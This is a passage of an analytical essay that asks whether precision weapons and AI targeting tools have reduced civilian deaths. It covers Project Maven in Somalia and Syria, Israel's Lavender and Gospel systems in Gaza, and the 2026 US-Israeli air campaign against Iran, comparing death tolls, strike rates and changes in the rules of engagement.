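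This shows that the choice of war and targets can outweigh a large gain in accuracy. It doesn't prove that guided bombs made the Afghan campaign deadlier, since unguided ones might have killed even more people in the same villages.

### Iraq and the campaign against Islamic State

There is no good figure for civilians killed by air strikes alone in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Conetta counts 29,199 bombs and missiles. Subtracting his estimate of civilian deaths in Afghanistan from his total for both wars leaves 3,200 to 4,300 in Iraq. That would be 110 to 147 deaths per thousand munitions, but the Iraqi figure includes people killed by tanks, artillery and soldiers at checkpoints, so the true rate for air strikes was lower.

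During the invasion, commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and according to a newspaper report that Conetta cites, Rumsfeld approved them all. Commanders expected these deaths even if the weapons hit their targets, so greater accuracy would have prevented few of them.

The Pentagon acknowledged 1,417 civilian deaths in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which began in 2014. Conetta (2017, updated 2020) puts American munitions used in the two countries since 2001 at more than 150,000, or about 120,000 excluding the 2003 invasion, most of them from the campaign against Islamic State. The acknowledged deaths come to about 12 per thousand munitions, an apparent improvement on Kosovo, where the rate was roughly twice as high.

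But the Kosovo figure comes from independent investigators, while the later one comes from the force that dropped the bombs. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) compared the military's files with evidence from strike sites. It found hundreds of uncounted deaths in a sample of cases and concluded that the military had dismissed many allegations with little inquiry. If the true toll was about twice the official one, there was no improvement since Kosovo.

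One of Khan's cases shows how a mistaken identification can go unrecorded. In July 2016 American special forces bombed what they took for three Islamic State staging areas at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. They had hit houses where farmers and their families were sheltering for the night. Because they had mistaken the houses for staging areas, they also counted the dead as fighters, so official records will tend to miss the errors that better target identification is supposed to prevent.

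Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, estimated that American strikes killed between 22,000 and 48,000 civilians in the two decades after September 2001 (reported in Common Dreams, 2021). Conetta's bomb totals for Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria come to about 220,000, which would mean 100 to 220 civilian deaths per thousand bombs. The independent counts do not support the claim that this rate has fallen since Kosovo, though whether it has depends mostly on which count one accepts.

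### Somalia before and after Maven

These campaigns provide evidence about accurate bombs but almost none about AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept, is the first attempt to compare civilian harm before and after the introduction of targeting software. The American military introduced Project Maven's image recognition at the Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017, a date Shabibi takes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars had been tracking alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so its records cover the periods before and after the change. The counts below are from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept version.

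| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Strikes that harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | |

At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. More frequent bombing therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

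The higher toll seems to come from more strikes harming civilians, since the average harmful strike killed between two and three civilians in both periods. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians (one in seven), compared with about 31 of the 153 later ones (one in five). With numbers this small, a difference in rates that large would appear by chance about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed. The increase in the number of strikes is much too large to attribute to chance.

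Supporters of AI had predicted that it would make strikes safer, but Shabibi's Intercept article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that it did. The headline also suggests that the software was to blame for the rise, which the numbers cannot establish. A spokesperson for Palantir, Maven's main contractor, replied that the technology is critical to protecting civilians but gave no figures.

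### What else changed

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those conditions, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the risk in each one. Maven could also have prevented some mistakes while the looser rules caused others, which would have hidden its benefit.

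Afghanistan shows that relaxing the rules can sharply increase bombing without Maven. The administration relaxed the rules there in 2017 too, and The Diplomat's *Report With Relaxed Restrictions More Civilians Died in Air Strikes in Afghanistan* (2020) attributes the later rise in civilian casualties to that decision. According to Statista's *Afghan civilians killed in airstrikes*, the number of munitions released more than tripled, from 1,337 in 2016 to 4,361 in 2017. Maven did not reach any battlefield until December 2017. The annual number of munitions released passed 7,000 in 2018.

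Civilian deaths per strike can also change sharply without new software or new rules. An analysis of United Nations data, reported by Common Dreams (2016), found that American strikes in Afghanistan killed one civilian for every 11 attacks in 2014 and one for every four in 2015. The rate nearly tripled in a year, compared with a rise of about a third in Somalia.

Minimum counts include only deaths that somebody reported. In rural Somalia, the militant group al-Shabab often forces the phone company to suspend service, as Sahan Journal notes, so some deaths probably never reach a monitor. But human rights investigators paid more attention to Somalia as the bombing grew, and may have documented a larger share of the deaths. It can also be hard to tell who was a civilian. The Nation describes an Amnesty International investigation of a strike that killed three men who were driving with a suspected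 al-Shabab member. One of the three worked for a telecom company, which insisted that he was a civilian.

It is also unclear how much the early software could have contributed. By Manson's account, the first Maven models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. The models may have done better in Somalia, because developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. If so, the military tried the software in the place where the military had the least reason to be careful. Today's models are far better, so the Somali results are a poor guide to their accuracy.

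Later years show that a government can have the software without striking often. Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, carried out a record 124 strikes in 2025. According to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026), that was more than under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined. Biden's four years, all after Maven's arrival, must therefore have averaged fewer than 31 strikes each, compared with about 76 a year in the two years after December 2017. Trump's withdrawal of most American troops from Somalia just before Biden took office explains part of the drop. The 2025 record followed Trump's return to office and another loosening of the rules.

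### The strike at Barisha

Researchers can link Maven to a particular disputed strike in only one of the cases Shabibi describes. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from work at an olive press. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the men's vehicle, killing both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm.

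Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, as it was designed to do. But the detection did not show who was inside, and the commander had to judge that in the middle of a raid. According to Manson, the observers had not seen the vehicle, so without Maven the three men might have driven home. Barisha is therefore a plausible example of the process critics fear, in which better detection adds a target that nobody identifies.

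The American military rejected Barakat's claim that the strike had harmed civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. A single case also cannot show how often Maven led to such attacks, or how often it helped a crew notice civilians and hold fire.

### A comparison that could isolate AI

As a first step, Airwars could divide the earlier period in its existing records at March 2017. That would separate strikes under the old rules, under the new rules without Maven, and under the new rules with it. A jump in the spring would suggest that the rules had an effect, and a second jump after December would suggest that the software did too. *A More Just Drone War Is Within Reach* (2022) recommends similar reasoning for Pakistan, where critics had judged President Obama's stricter standard by total deaths rather than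 by how the death rate changed over time. But the middle period in Somalia lasted only about nine months and may contain too few strikes to support a conclusion.

A better test would need records that only the Pentagon has. The Pentagon would have to disclose which strikes Maven contributed to, so that researchers could compare them with other strikes in the same country and months, under the same rules. Researchers would also need to know the type of target in each strike, because commanders may have used the software mainly for moving vehicles, which are easy to misidentify. To find out whether Maven added targets, as it seems to have done at Barisha, they would need a list of everything it detected and what officers did about each detection. Somebody outside the military would also have to count the dead.

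Somalia alone has had too few strikes to show whether the software changed the share that were harmful. To have a good chance of detecting a change from one harmful strike in seven to one in five, researchers would need nearly 700 strikes with the software and as many without it. The campaign against Islamic State could provide enough, since Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month as Somalia, but the military still classifies the number of strikes Maven aided.

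Official information about Somalia has become scarcer. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, when it carried out a record number of strikes, and it had acknowledged another 106 strikes by 3 December 2026, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026).

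## Israel's use of AI target selection in Gaza

In the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days of the war that followed, bombing on a far larger scale than American forces had in Somalia. Israeli officers, most of them speaking anonymously, have since described to journalists the software used in many of these strikes. The Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

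The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published the first detailed account, *A mass assassination factory*, in November 2023. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham followed with *Lavender*, which included testimony from six intelligence officers who had served in the war. A New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It supports much of the earlier reporting but differs on some points.

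### The three systems

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, compares information from sources such as phone calls, satellite images and phone signals, and recommends buildings to bomb, including private homes where suspected militants live. A person checks each target before the attack, but a former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that the check need not take long.

Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Its developers trained it on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which features those members shared and looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It then gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of features that could raise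 such a score, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target. Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people at its peak, most of them junior. One officer said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and the software then also marked police officers and rescue workers. A source who had worked with the developers said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Software trained on such examples will tend to mark other civilians with similar phone habits.

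Where's Daddy tracked marked people and alerted an officer when one of them seemed to have gone home. The army often bombed these homes at night, when the family was there too, because people were easier to find at home. One officer described adding about 1,200 names to the tracking list, without asking a superior, because the number of attacks had fallen.

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes another tool, which the Israeli military used to monitor evacuations. The organization based its account partly on residents' personal data that the military had published online, apparently by mistake.

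### How much faster target selection became

The best-known figures for the speed of target production come from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, who said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas its new software produced 100 a day in the May 2021 war. That would be a 730-fold increase, but it compares a slow year with a day of war. Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014, five years before it set up the AI-based division Kochavi was describing, so analysts could evidently prepare thousands of targets without it.

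In early November 2023 the military said that this division had identified more than 12,000 targets in the new war. It did not say how many of them the software had proposed.

The strike counts in the table are from +972 Magazine, and the last column divides them by the number of days.

| War in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
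| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The 2021 war was the first in which Israel used the new software, yet it carried out fewer strikes a day than in 2008 or 2012, so faster target production did not by itself increase the pace of strikes. Faster production may have mattered more in a long war. Intelligence officers said that the air force ran out of valuable targets after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021, but in 2023 it kept striking. By mid-December it had hit more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

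### What a 10 percent error rate leaves out

According to Abraham, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of Lavender's selections about two weeks into the war and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers treat the list almost as an order. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. That check could not catch a male civilian whom the software had marked by mistake.

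The 20-second reviews seem to have been at least partly a choice. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 300 people about 15 working days, and the targeting division had hundreds of staff, although they had other work and not all of them could have done this job. Another officer defended the short reviews, saying that a junior militant was not worth the time. Quick approval also encourages automation bias, which researchers have measured in experiments.

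If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed wrongly. But the army measured the rate only once, and lowering the threshold would have added more civilians. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members. Even if Lavender had found all of them, the other 7,000 people, or 19 percent of the list, would not have been Hamas members. Some were surely members of Islamic Jihad, so this does not prove that the error rate was higher, but it is a reason to doubt that 10 percent applied when the list was longest.

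The check also tested whether the person listed belonged to Hamas, not who was in the house when the bomb fell. According to one officer, most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Sometimes the target left before the strike. In one case the army believed its target was home at 8 p.m. and bombed the building at 3 a.m. He had already moved elsewhere with his family, but two other families with children were inside.

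Most importantly, the error rate doesn't count the other people in the house. One officer described a typical calculation as one militant and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses and everyone inside dies. In the second column, the targeted man is away for one strike in five.

| | Always at home | Away in 1 of 5 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Militants killed | 90 | 72 |
| Wrongly marked men killed | 10 | 8 |
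| Other residents killed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Civilians killed per militant | 11 | 14 |

These numbers are invented to illustrate proportions, and most real strikes probably killed fewer people. Perfect identification would prevent the ten mistaken strikes in the first column and reduce civilian deaths from 1,010 to 900, or by 11 percent. The remaining 900 deaths would result from the decision to bomb militants at home.

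Nobody seems to have measured how often human analysts made the same mistakes. One officer put more trust in the statistics than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. It is fair to ask how human analysts compare with the system, but the army made this hard to measure by stopping the usual checks after strikes on junior targets. As a result, officers often did not know whether they had killed the right man or how many others had died.

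### The civilian casualty limit

Israel has four levels of permitted risk to civilians, which allow no deaths, up to five, up to ten or up to 20. Before October 2023, officers approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian to be hurt, and the limit rarely reached ten. Kingsley reports that the military leadership made 20 the standard limit at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023. It also let mid-ranking officers approve the strikes and added the lowest-ranking fighters to the permitted targets.

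Abraham's sources said that the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant was 15 or 20, and one said that it "went up and down". When it fell to five for a time, that officer found it hard to attack anyone, because killing a whole family at home would exceed it. When the target was a senior commander, the army several times approved a strike that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians. One of these strikes hit the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023, and Airwars counted at least 149 civilians and between three and 24 fighters killed.

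An order of 8 October also limited the number of civilians that all strikes combined could endanger to 500 a day. Shay proposed a similar limit on total harm from drone strikes, but for each area. The military leadership removed the Israeli limit after two days. A West Point legal scholar told the New York Times that officers might have read such a limit as a quota.

A limit on civilian casualties protects people only if the civilians are counted correctly. To save time, officers often used a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and estimated from phone signals how many residents had left each one. If half of a sector's people seemed to have gone, the model counted a house with ten residents as holding five. It did not account for families crowding together in wartime, and it failed when the phone network did. American special operations officers warned from November that its estimates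 were badly wrong.

The Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City had 16 residents before the war. By 16 November 2023, most of the neighbourhood had left, so the model would have estimated that only a handful of people were inside. But relatives had moved in, and there were 52. An Israeli strike killed at least 42 of them, according to two survivors. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. A limit of 20 expected civilian deaths, or even five, would probably have allowed the strike.

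### Junior targets and unguided bombs

Three intelligence officers told Abraham that the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants marked by Lavender. One said that guided bombs were expensive and scarce, and that the army did not want to waste them on unimportant people. If a junior target lived in a tall building, the army might leave him alone, because killing him would have required a costly bomb that could destroy a single floor. If the building had only a few storeys, an unguided bomb could bring it down on everyone inside.

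Israeli officers used the least accurate weapons with the fastest method of selecting targets, contrary to the expectation that AI would make strikes more precise. The case also fits poorly with the criticism that precise weapons make force easier to use, because the officers found these strikes acceptable without accurate bombs. They had a higher casualty limit and a long list of names, and they chose cheap weapons because they considered the targets unimportant. In terms of the earlier model, targets became easier to find while the harm per strike rose.

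Bombs then became the scarce resource. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

The share of Israel's bombs that were unguided is less certain. American intelligence put it at about 45 percent in December 2023, according to CNN. The Israeli military says that a "clear majority" of its munitions were guided and that aircraft computers help pilots drop unguided ones accurately. Both statements could be true if the guided share was a little over half or rose later. Kingsley reports that the air force was running low on guidance kits by November.

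Guided bombs could also kill families. On 10 October 2023, a one-ton guided bomb hit the house where Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, was visiting relatives. It killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old boy.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the claim that software chose its targets. In a written reply to the Guardian, which published the Lavender story alongside +972, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence on members of armed groups and said that being listed there did not make a person a confirmed target. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own stricter orders.

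The reply adds that commanders judge the proportionality of each strike separately and do not carry out strikes that fail the test. The group that analyses a planned strike often includes a military lawyer. Officers choose munitions with the building, its surroundings and nearby civilians in mind, and the military investigates exceptional incidents. A member of an organised armed group is a lawful target under the law of war, whatever his rank. The reply also denies any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

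Some of the evidence supports this account. Sixteen soldiers and officials told Kingsley about databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, and Kingsley names Lavender as one of them. In some units, officers confirmed a man as a target only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas. But three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on the list alone. The military may therefore be describing the written procedure, and the officers what some units did under pressure.

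The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. The speaker stressed that people make the final decision. A fixed limit of 20 deaths for every junior target is also hard to reconcile with judging each strike individually, although officers could still have rejected strikes below the limit. In late 2024 the military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement after 7 October and said they remained lawful.

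Defenders of the campaign also point out that Hamas fires rockets from residential areas, stores weapons in homes and runs tunnels beneath hospitals and schools. Several of the officers who criticised the bombing agreed that this puts civilians in danger. The argument explains deaths around a rocket launcher or a tunnel entrance better than deaths in a militant's home. Abraham's sources said the army routinely chose to attack junior militants in houses where no military activity was taking place.

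The military says that the Gospel helped to reduce civilian casualties but has not published figures to support this. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that Israel has used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It also cautions that outsiders cannot fully test the reports about Lavender without access to the software.

### Death tolls and the share of combatants

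Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 74,812 dead by early December 2026, according to *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026) from WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency. The total includes deaths from artillery and ground troops, so it does not isolate deaths from AI-assisted strikes. The ministry is part of the Hamas-run government and does not separate civilians from fighters, but outside experts generally consider its records reliable, according to AP's *More than 1,000 people have been killed in Gaza during ceasefire* (2026). The count also misses people still under the rubble. Officials register deaths at hospitals, and most of the Malaka family's dead never reached one.

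Aizenberg (2026), in *Everything You Need to Know About Gaza’s Fatality Numbers*, argues from a strongly pro-Israeli position that Gaza's death toll may include natural deaths and people killed by Hamas, and denies that the Israeli military ever accepted a figure of 70,000. Aizenberg's best point is that Hamas first said it had lost 48 fighters in the 2008–09 war and later admitted to between 600 and 700, which matched Israel's estimate. This is a good reason not to rely on Hamas's count of dead fighters, but it casts less doubt on the total death toll, and Aizenberg concedes that the totals in past wars were plausible.

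The estimates below of the share of the dead who were fighters therefore use Israeli counts of fighters killed and Palestinian counts of all deaths. The fighter count for May 2025 comes from a classified Israeli intelligence database of named fighters, which the Guardian and its Israeli partners reported on that August. The Israeli military disputed the figures they reported, and Israeli officials had publicly claimed that about 20,000 fighters had been killed.

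| Period | All deaths | Fighters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to late November 2023 | 14,800 | 1,000–3,000 | 7–20% |
| October 2023 to May 2025 | about 53,000 | about 8,900 | 17% |
| Ceasefire, October 2025 to mid-2026 | 1,005 | about 420 | 42% |
| Ceasefire, October 2025 to September 2026 | 1,369 | 500–550 | 37–40% |

A database of named fighters misses those whom Israel could not identify, so 17 percent is probably too low. If the 20,000 figure was right, the share was closer to 40 percent. The early estimates are too high if officers included wrongly marked men in the militant count, as American officers did at Tokhar in Syria.

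Killing continued at a lower rate after the ceasefire of October 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* says that at least half of those killed in the first nine months were probably combatants, and The Yeshiva World's *Civilian Casualty Ratio In Gaza Drops Below 1:1* (2026) reports the military's claim of fewer than one civilian death per militant. The counts in the table support neither statement. The Yeshiva World cites about 550 militants killed, while Confino's *Israel har dræbt omkring 500 terrorister under våbenhvilen i Gaza* (2026) gives the military's figure as about 500. Palestine News Network's *1,369 Palestinians Killed in Gaza Since Cease-Fire Took Effect, Medical Sources Say* (2026) gives the total death toll for the same month. These figures imply that about 1.5 to 1.7 civilians were killed per militant. The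 military's ratio may cover only air strikes, while the total also includes people killed by shelling and gunfire.

Israel is still targeting people from lists of names. In October 2026 its head of military intelligence told the cabinet that two-thirds of the 7 October attackers were dead and that Israel would reach the remaining 2,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF intelligence chief*. AP's *Israeli strike kills Hamas' military chief in Gaza* (2026) reports that a strike on Gaza City on 6 December killed Nafiz Sobaih, the head of Hamas's military wing.

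The harm per bomb was very high at the start of the war. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks. Subtracting Israel's estimate of the fighters killed from the death toll leaves about 390 to 460 civilian deaths per thousand munitions, roughly 20 times the rate in Kosovo. Gaza is far more crowded than Kosovo, and ground fighting caused some of the deaths. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the army had also decided to bomb militants at home and to accept more civilian deaths in each strike.

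### Whether the new rules would have done the same without AI

Israel had tried to kill Shaldan al-Najjar once before, in August 2014. That time, officers phoned the neighbours twice and fired a small warning shot at the roof, and everyone escaped, including Najjar. The order of 7 October 2023 made such warnings optional, and officers rarely gave them afterwards. Najjar was already a known commander in 2014, so Israel did not need Lavender to identify him. The change in rules is enough to explain why his relatives died in the second attack.

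Public opinion had once helped keep the rules strict. In 2002 a one-ton bomb killed the Hamas commander Salah Shehade and 16 other people, 12 of them children, and caused an outcry in Israel and abroad. The next year, fearing a repeat, the air force used a quarter-ton bomb on a meeting of Hamas leaders, who escaped. After 7 October 2023 much of that political pressure disappeared. On 9 October the military's spokesman said that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy".

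The timing also suggests that rules mattered more than Lavender at first. Israel struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or 537 a day, compared with about 410 a day over the next 30. Half of the early targets were high-rises and public buildings. Officers told +972 Magazine that the army bombed these mainly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. After two weeks the dead included 1,903 children and about 1,000 women. The army gave its general approval to use Lavender's lists at about that time, so most of these deaths probably did not depend on the lists. If the mass bombing of junior militants ended as early as one officer said, the approval came near the end of the period when it would have mattered most.

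AI may still have had a large effect. The Gospel was in use from the beginning, and a senior officer had said earlier in 2023 that the army could, for the first time, produce targets faster than it attacked them. The software therefore probably produced some of the stored targets. The air force went through much of this target bank within days, according to 11 officers and officials, and analysts came under heavy pressure to find more. The decision to attack every member of Hamas's armed wing had also created too much work for the old method, in which officers investigated each person separately.

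A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the software's effect. If Israel had struck the same 2,687 targets in the first five days without it, then slowed to the pace of its earlier wars, between 103 and 188 a day, it would have hit about 5,800 to 8,300 targets in 35 days instead of 15,000. On that assumption, AI accounts for about half of the strikes. The true effect was probably smaller, because the ground invasion in late October would have produced new targets anyway, and officers could always have chosen more high-rises, since, according to one former intelligence official, every building in Gaza had some connection to Hamas.

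Even the lower figure would have meant about as many targets in five weeks as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, with a limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike where officers had previously often allowed none. The new rules alone would therefore have made the war far deadlier than any earlier one in Gaza. AI probably made it deadlier still by supplying names and addresses after the target bank ran low.

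Israel later tightened the rules while keeping the software. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate threat. By late January they needed it for nearly all such strikes. Munitions use fell by more than four-fifths, from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November to fewer than 2,500 a month between February and May 2024. The new limits explain only part of the fall, because the army was also saving ammunition and had already destroyed or damaged most of Gaza's homes. But the fall shows that an army can sharply reduce its bombing even when it has software able to mark tens of thousands of people.

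## The 2026 air war on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and continued until a ceasefire took effect on 8 April. The first day's strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They also destroyed an elementary school in the southern city of Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. The campaign was the largest test so far of the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the image recognition that American forces tried in Somalia eight years earlier.

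### The pace of the bombing

The two air forces together hit about 4,000 targets in the first four days, according to Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). It compared the campaign with official figures for earlier ones.

| Campaign | Period | Targets | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition against Islamic State | first six months | just over 3,000 | about 17 |
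| Israel in Gaza | to 1 November 2023 | 11,000 | 478 |
| Israel in Lebanon | first day, September 2024 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| United States in Yemen | 52 days, 2025 | more than 1,000 | about 20 |
| Israel in Iran | 12 days, June 2025 | 900 | 75 |
| United States and Israel in Iran | first four days, 2026 | about 4,000 | 1,000 |

The United States announced its half of the 4,000 targets, but Airwars estimated Israel's half from the 500 targets Israel reported on the first day. That estimate may be too high. Israel later reported a total of more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, and at that ratio the 2,500 strikes it had announced by 5 March would have hit about 1,400 targets. Even with the lower figure, the two air forces hit more targets in a few days than the coalition against Islamic State hit in its first six months.

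Together, the United States and Israel hit targets about twice as fast as Israel had at the start of the Gaza war, mainly because two militaries were striking instead of one. American forces averaged about 500 targets a day and Israel between 350 and 500, so neither was clearly faster than Israel had been in Gaza.

The change was still very large for the United States. A year earlier, the same regional command had hit about 20 targets a day in Yemen. It already had Maven then, so the software alone cannot explain the pace in Iran. The United States had chosen a much larger war, against a state with many more bases, missile sites and arms factories.

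The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and then settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS data summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* (2026). Aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest and new targets took time to prepare. American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, 8,000 by 21 March and more than 13,000 by 6 April. The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026) gives an average of 273 a day for the last two weeks.

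By then Iran's air defences were so weak that aircraft could drop guided bombs instead of firing expensive long-range missiles. Each strike cost less, but the pace of strikes did not rise, probably because the supply of aircraft, crews and prepared targets limited it more than money did.

Reports of 1,000 targets a day and 1,000 an hour describe different things. The daily figure fits the opening day, and perhaps the two air forces' combined average over the first four days. The hourly figure matches the US Army's earlier goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour with Maven, which counted decisions to reject a target. It cannot be a rate of strikes, because at that rate American forces would have hit all 13,000 targets in 13 hours.

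### What Maven and Claude did

Before and during the campaign, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. It also helped evaluate strikes afterwards. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that it helped officers choose weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven, and two people familiar with the combination told the Washington Post that it let staff plan battles during the fighting, when such planning had previously taken weeks. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

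None of this shows how many targets the software found that analysts would have missed. The United States had spent decades preparing plans and target lists for a war with Iran. Israeli intelligence supplied many of the locations, and planners added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack. A program that ranks 1,000 stored targets saves staff time but does not add new targets to the list.

By July, after fighting had resumed, Admiral Brad Cooper reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). His warning suggests that software cannot keep producing worthwhile targets indefinitely, at least when officers are looking for military sites rather than individual members of an armed group.

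Researchers may never learn which strikes depended on AI. An American military spokesperson said that the use of AI in targeting may not be traceable afterwards, according to *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop*, a report by Human Rights Activists in Iran, written with Airwars and the Center for Civilians in Conflict. If so, researchers could not compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, even if the Pentagon released its records.

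### Counting the dead

Human Rights Activists in Iran, a group based in Washington and The Hague, recorded at least 1,443 civilian deaths from American and Israeli air strikes by 23 March, including 217 children. The group counts a death only when at least two independent sources agree on the main details, and it keeps Iranian government figures separate. Internet traffic in Iran had dropped to about 1 percent of normal, so the group probably missed many deaths.

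Counts for the whole campaign differ widely. The table draws on *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran*, a compilation by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. HRANA is the news agency of Human Rights Activists in Iran, and Hengaw is a Kurdish human rights organisation based in Norway.

| Source | Up to | Civilians | Military | Unclassified | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRANA | 7 April | 1,701 | 1,221 | 714 | 3,636 |
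| Hengaw | 8 April | 1,030 | 6,620 | – | 7,650 |
| Iran's Health Ministry, cited by the UN | 7 April | 2,362 | – | – | – |
| Iran's Health Ministry | 8 April | – | – | – | 3,468 |

The ministry's civilian count is less of an outlier than it looks. If everyone HRANA could not classify was a civilian, HRANA's civilian count would be 2,415, slightly above the ministry's.

Hengaw's figures support a much more favourable view of the campaign. By its count, 13.5 percent of the dead were civilians, or one for every 6.4 members of the military and security forces. Iran Prism's *Six to One*, an article on an anonymous website, uses this ratio to argue that the attackers distinguished civilians from combatants about as well as in the 1991 air war against Iraq and better than in Kosovo.

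Hengaw identifies each victim by name and looks for supporting evidence such as a photograph or a death certificate, so its civilian count is a minimum. Iran Prism allows for an undercount of 10 to 25 percent, which would put the true toll at no more than about 1,290. But Human Rights Activists in Iran had already verified 1,443 civilian deaths two weeks before the ceasefire.

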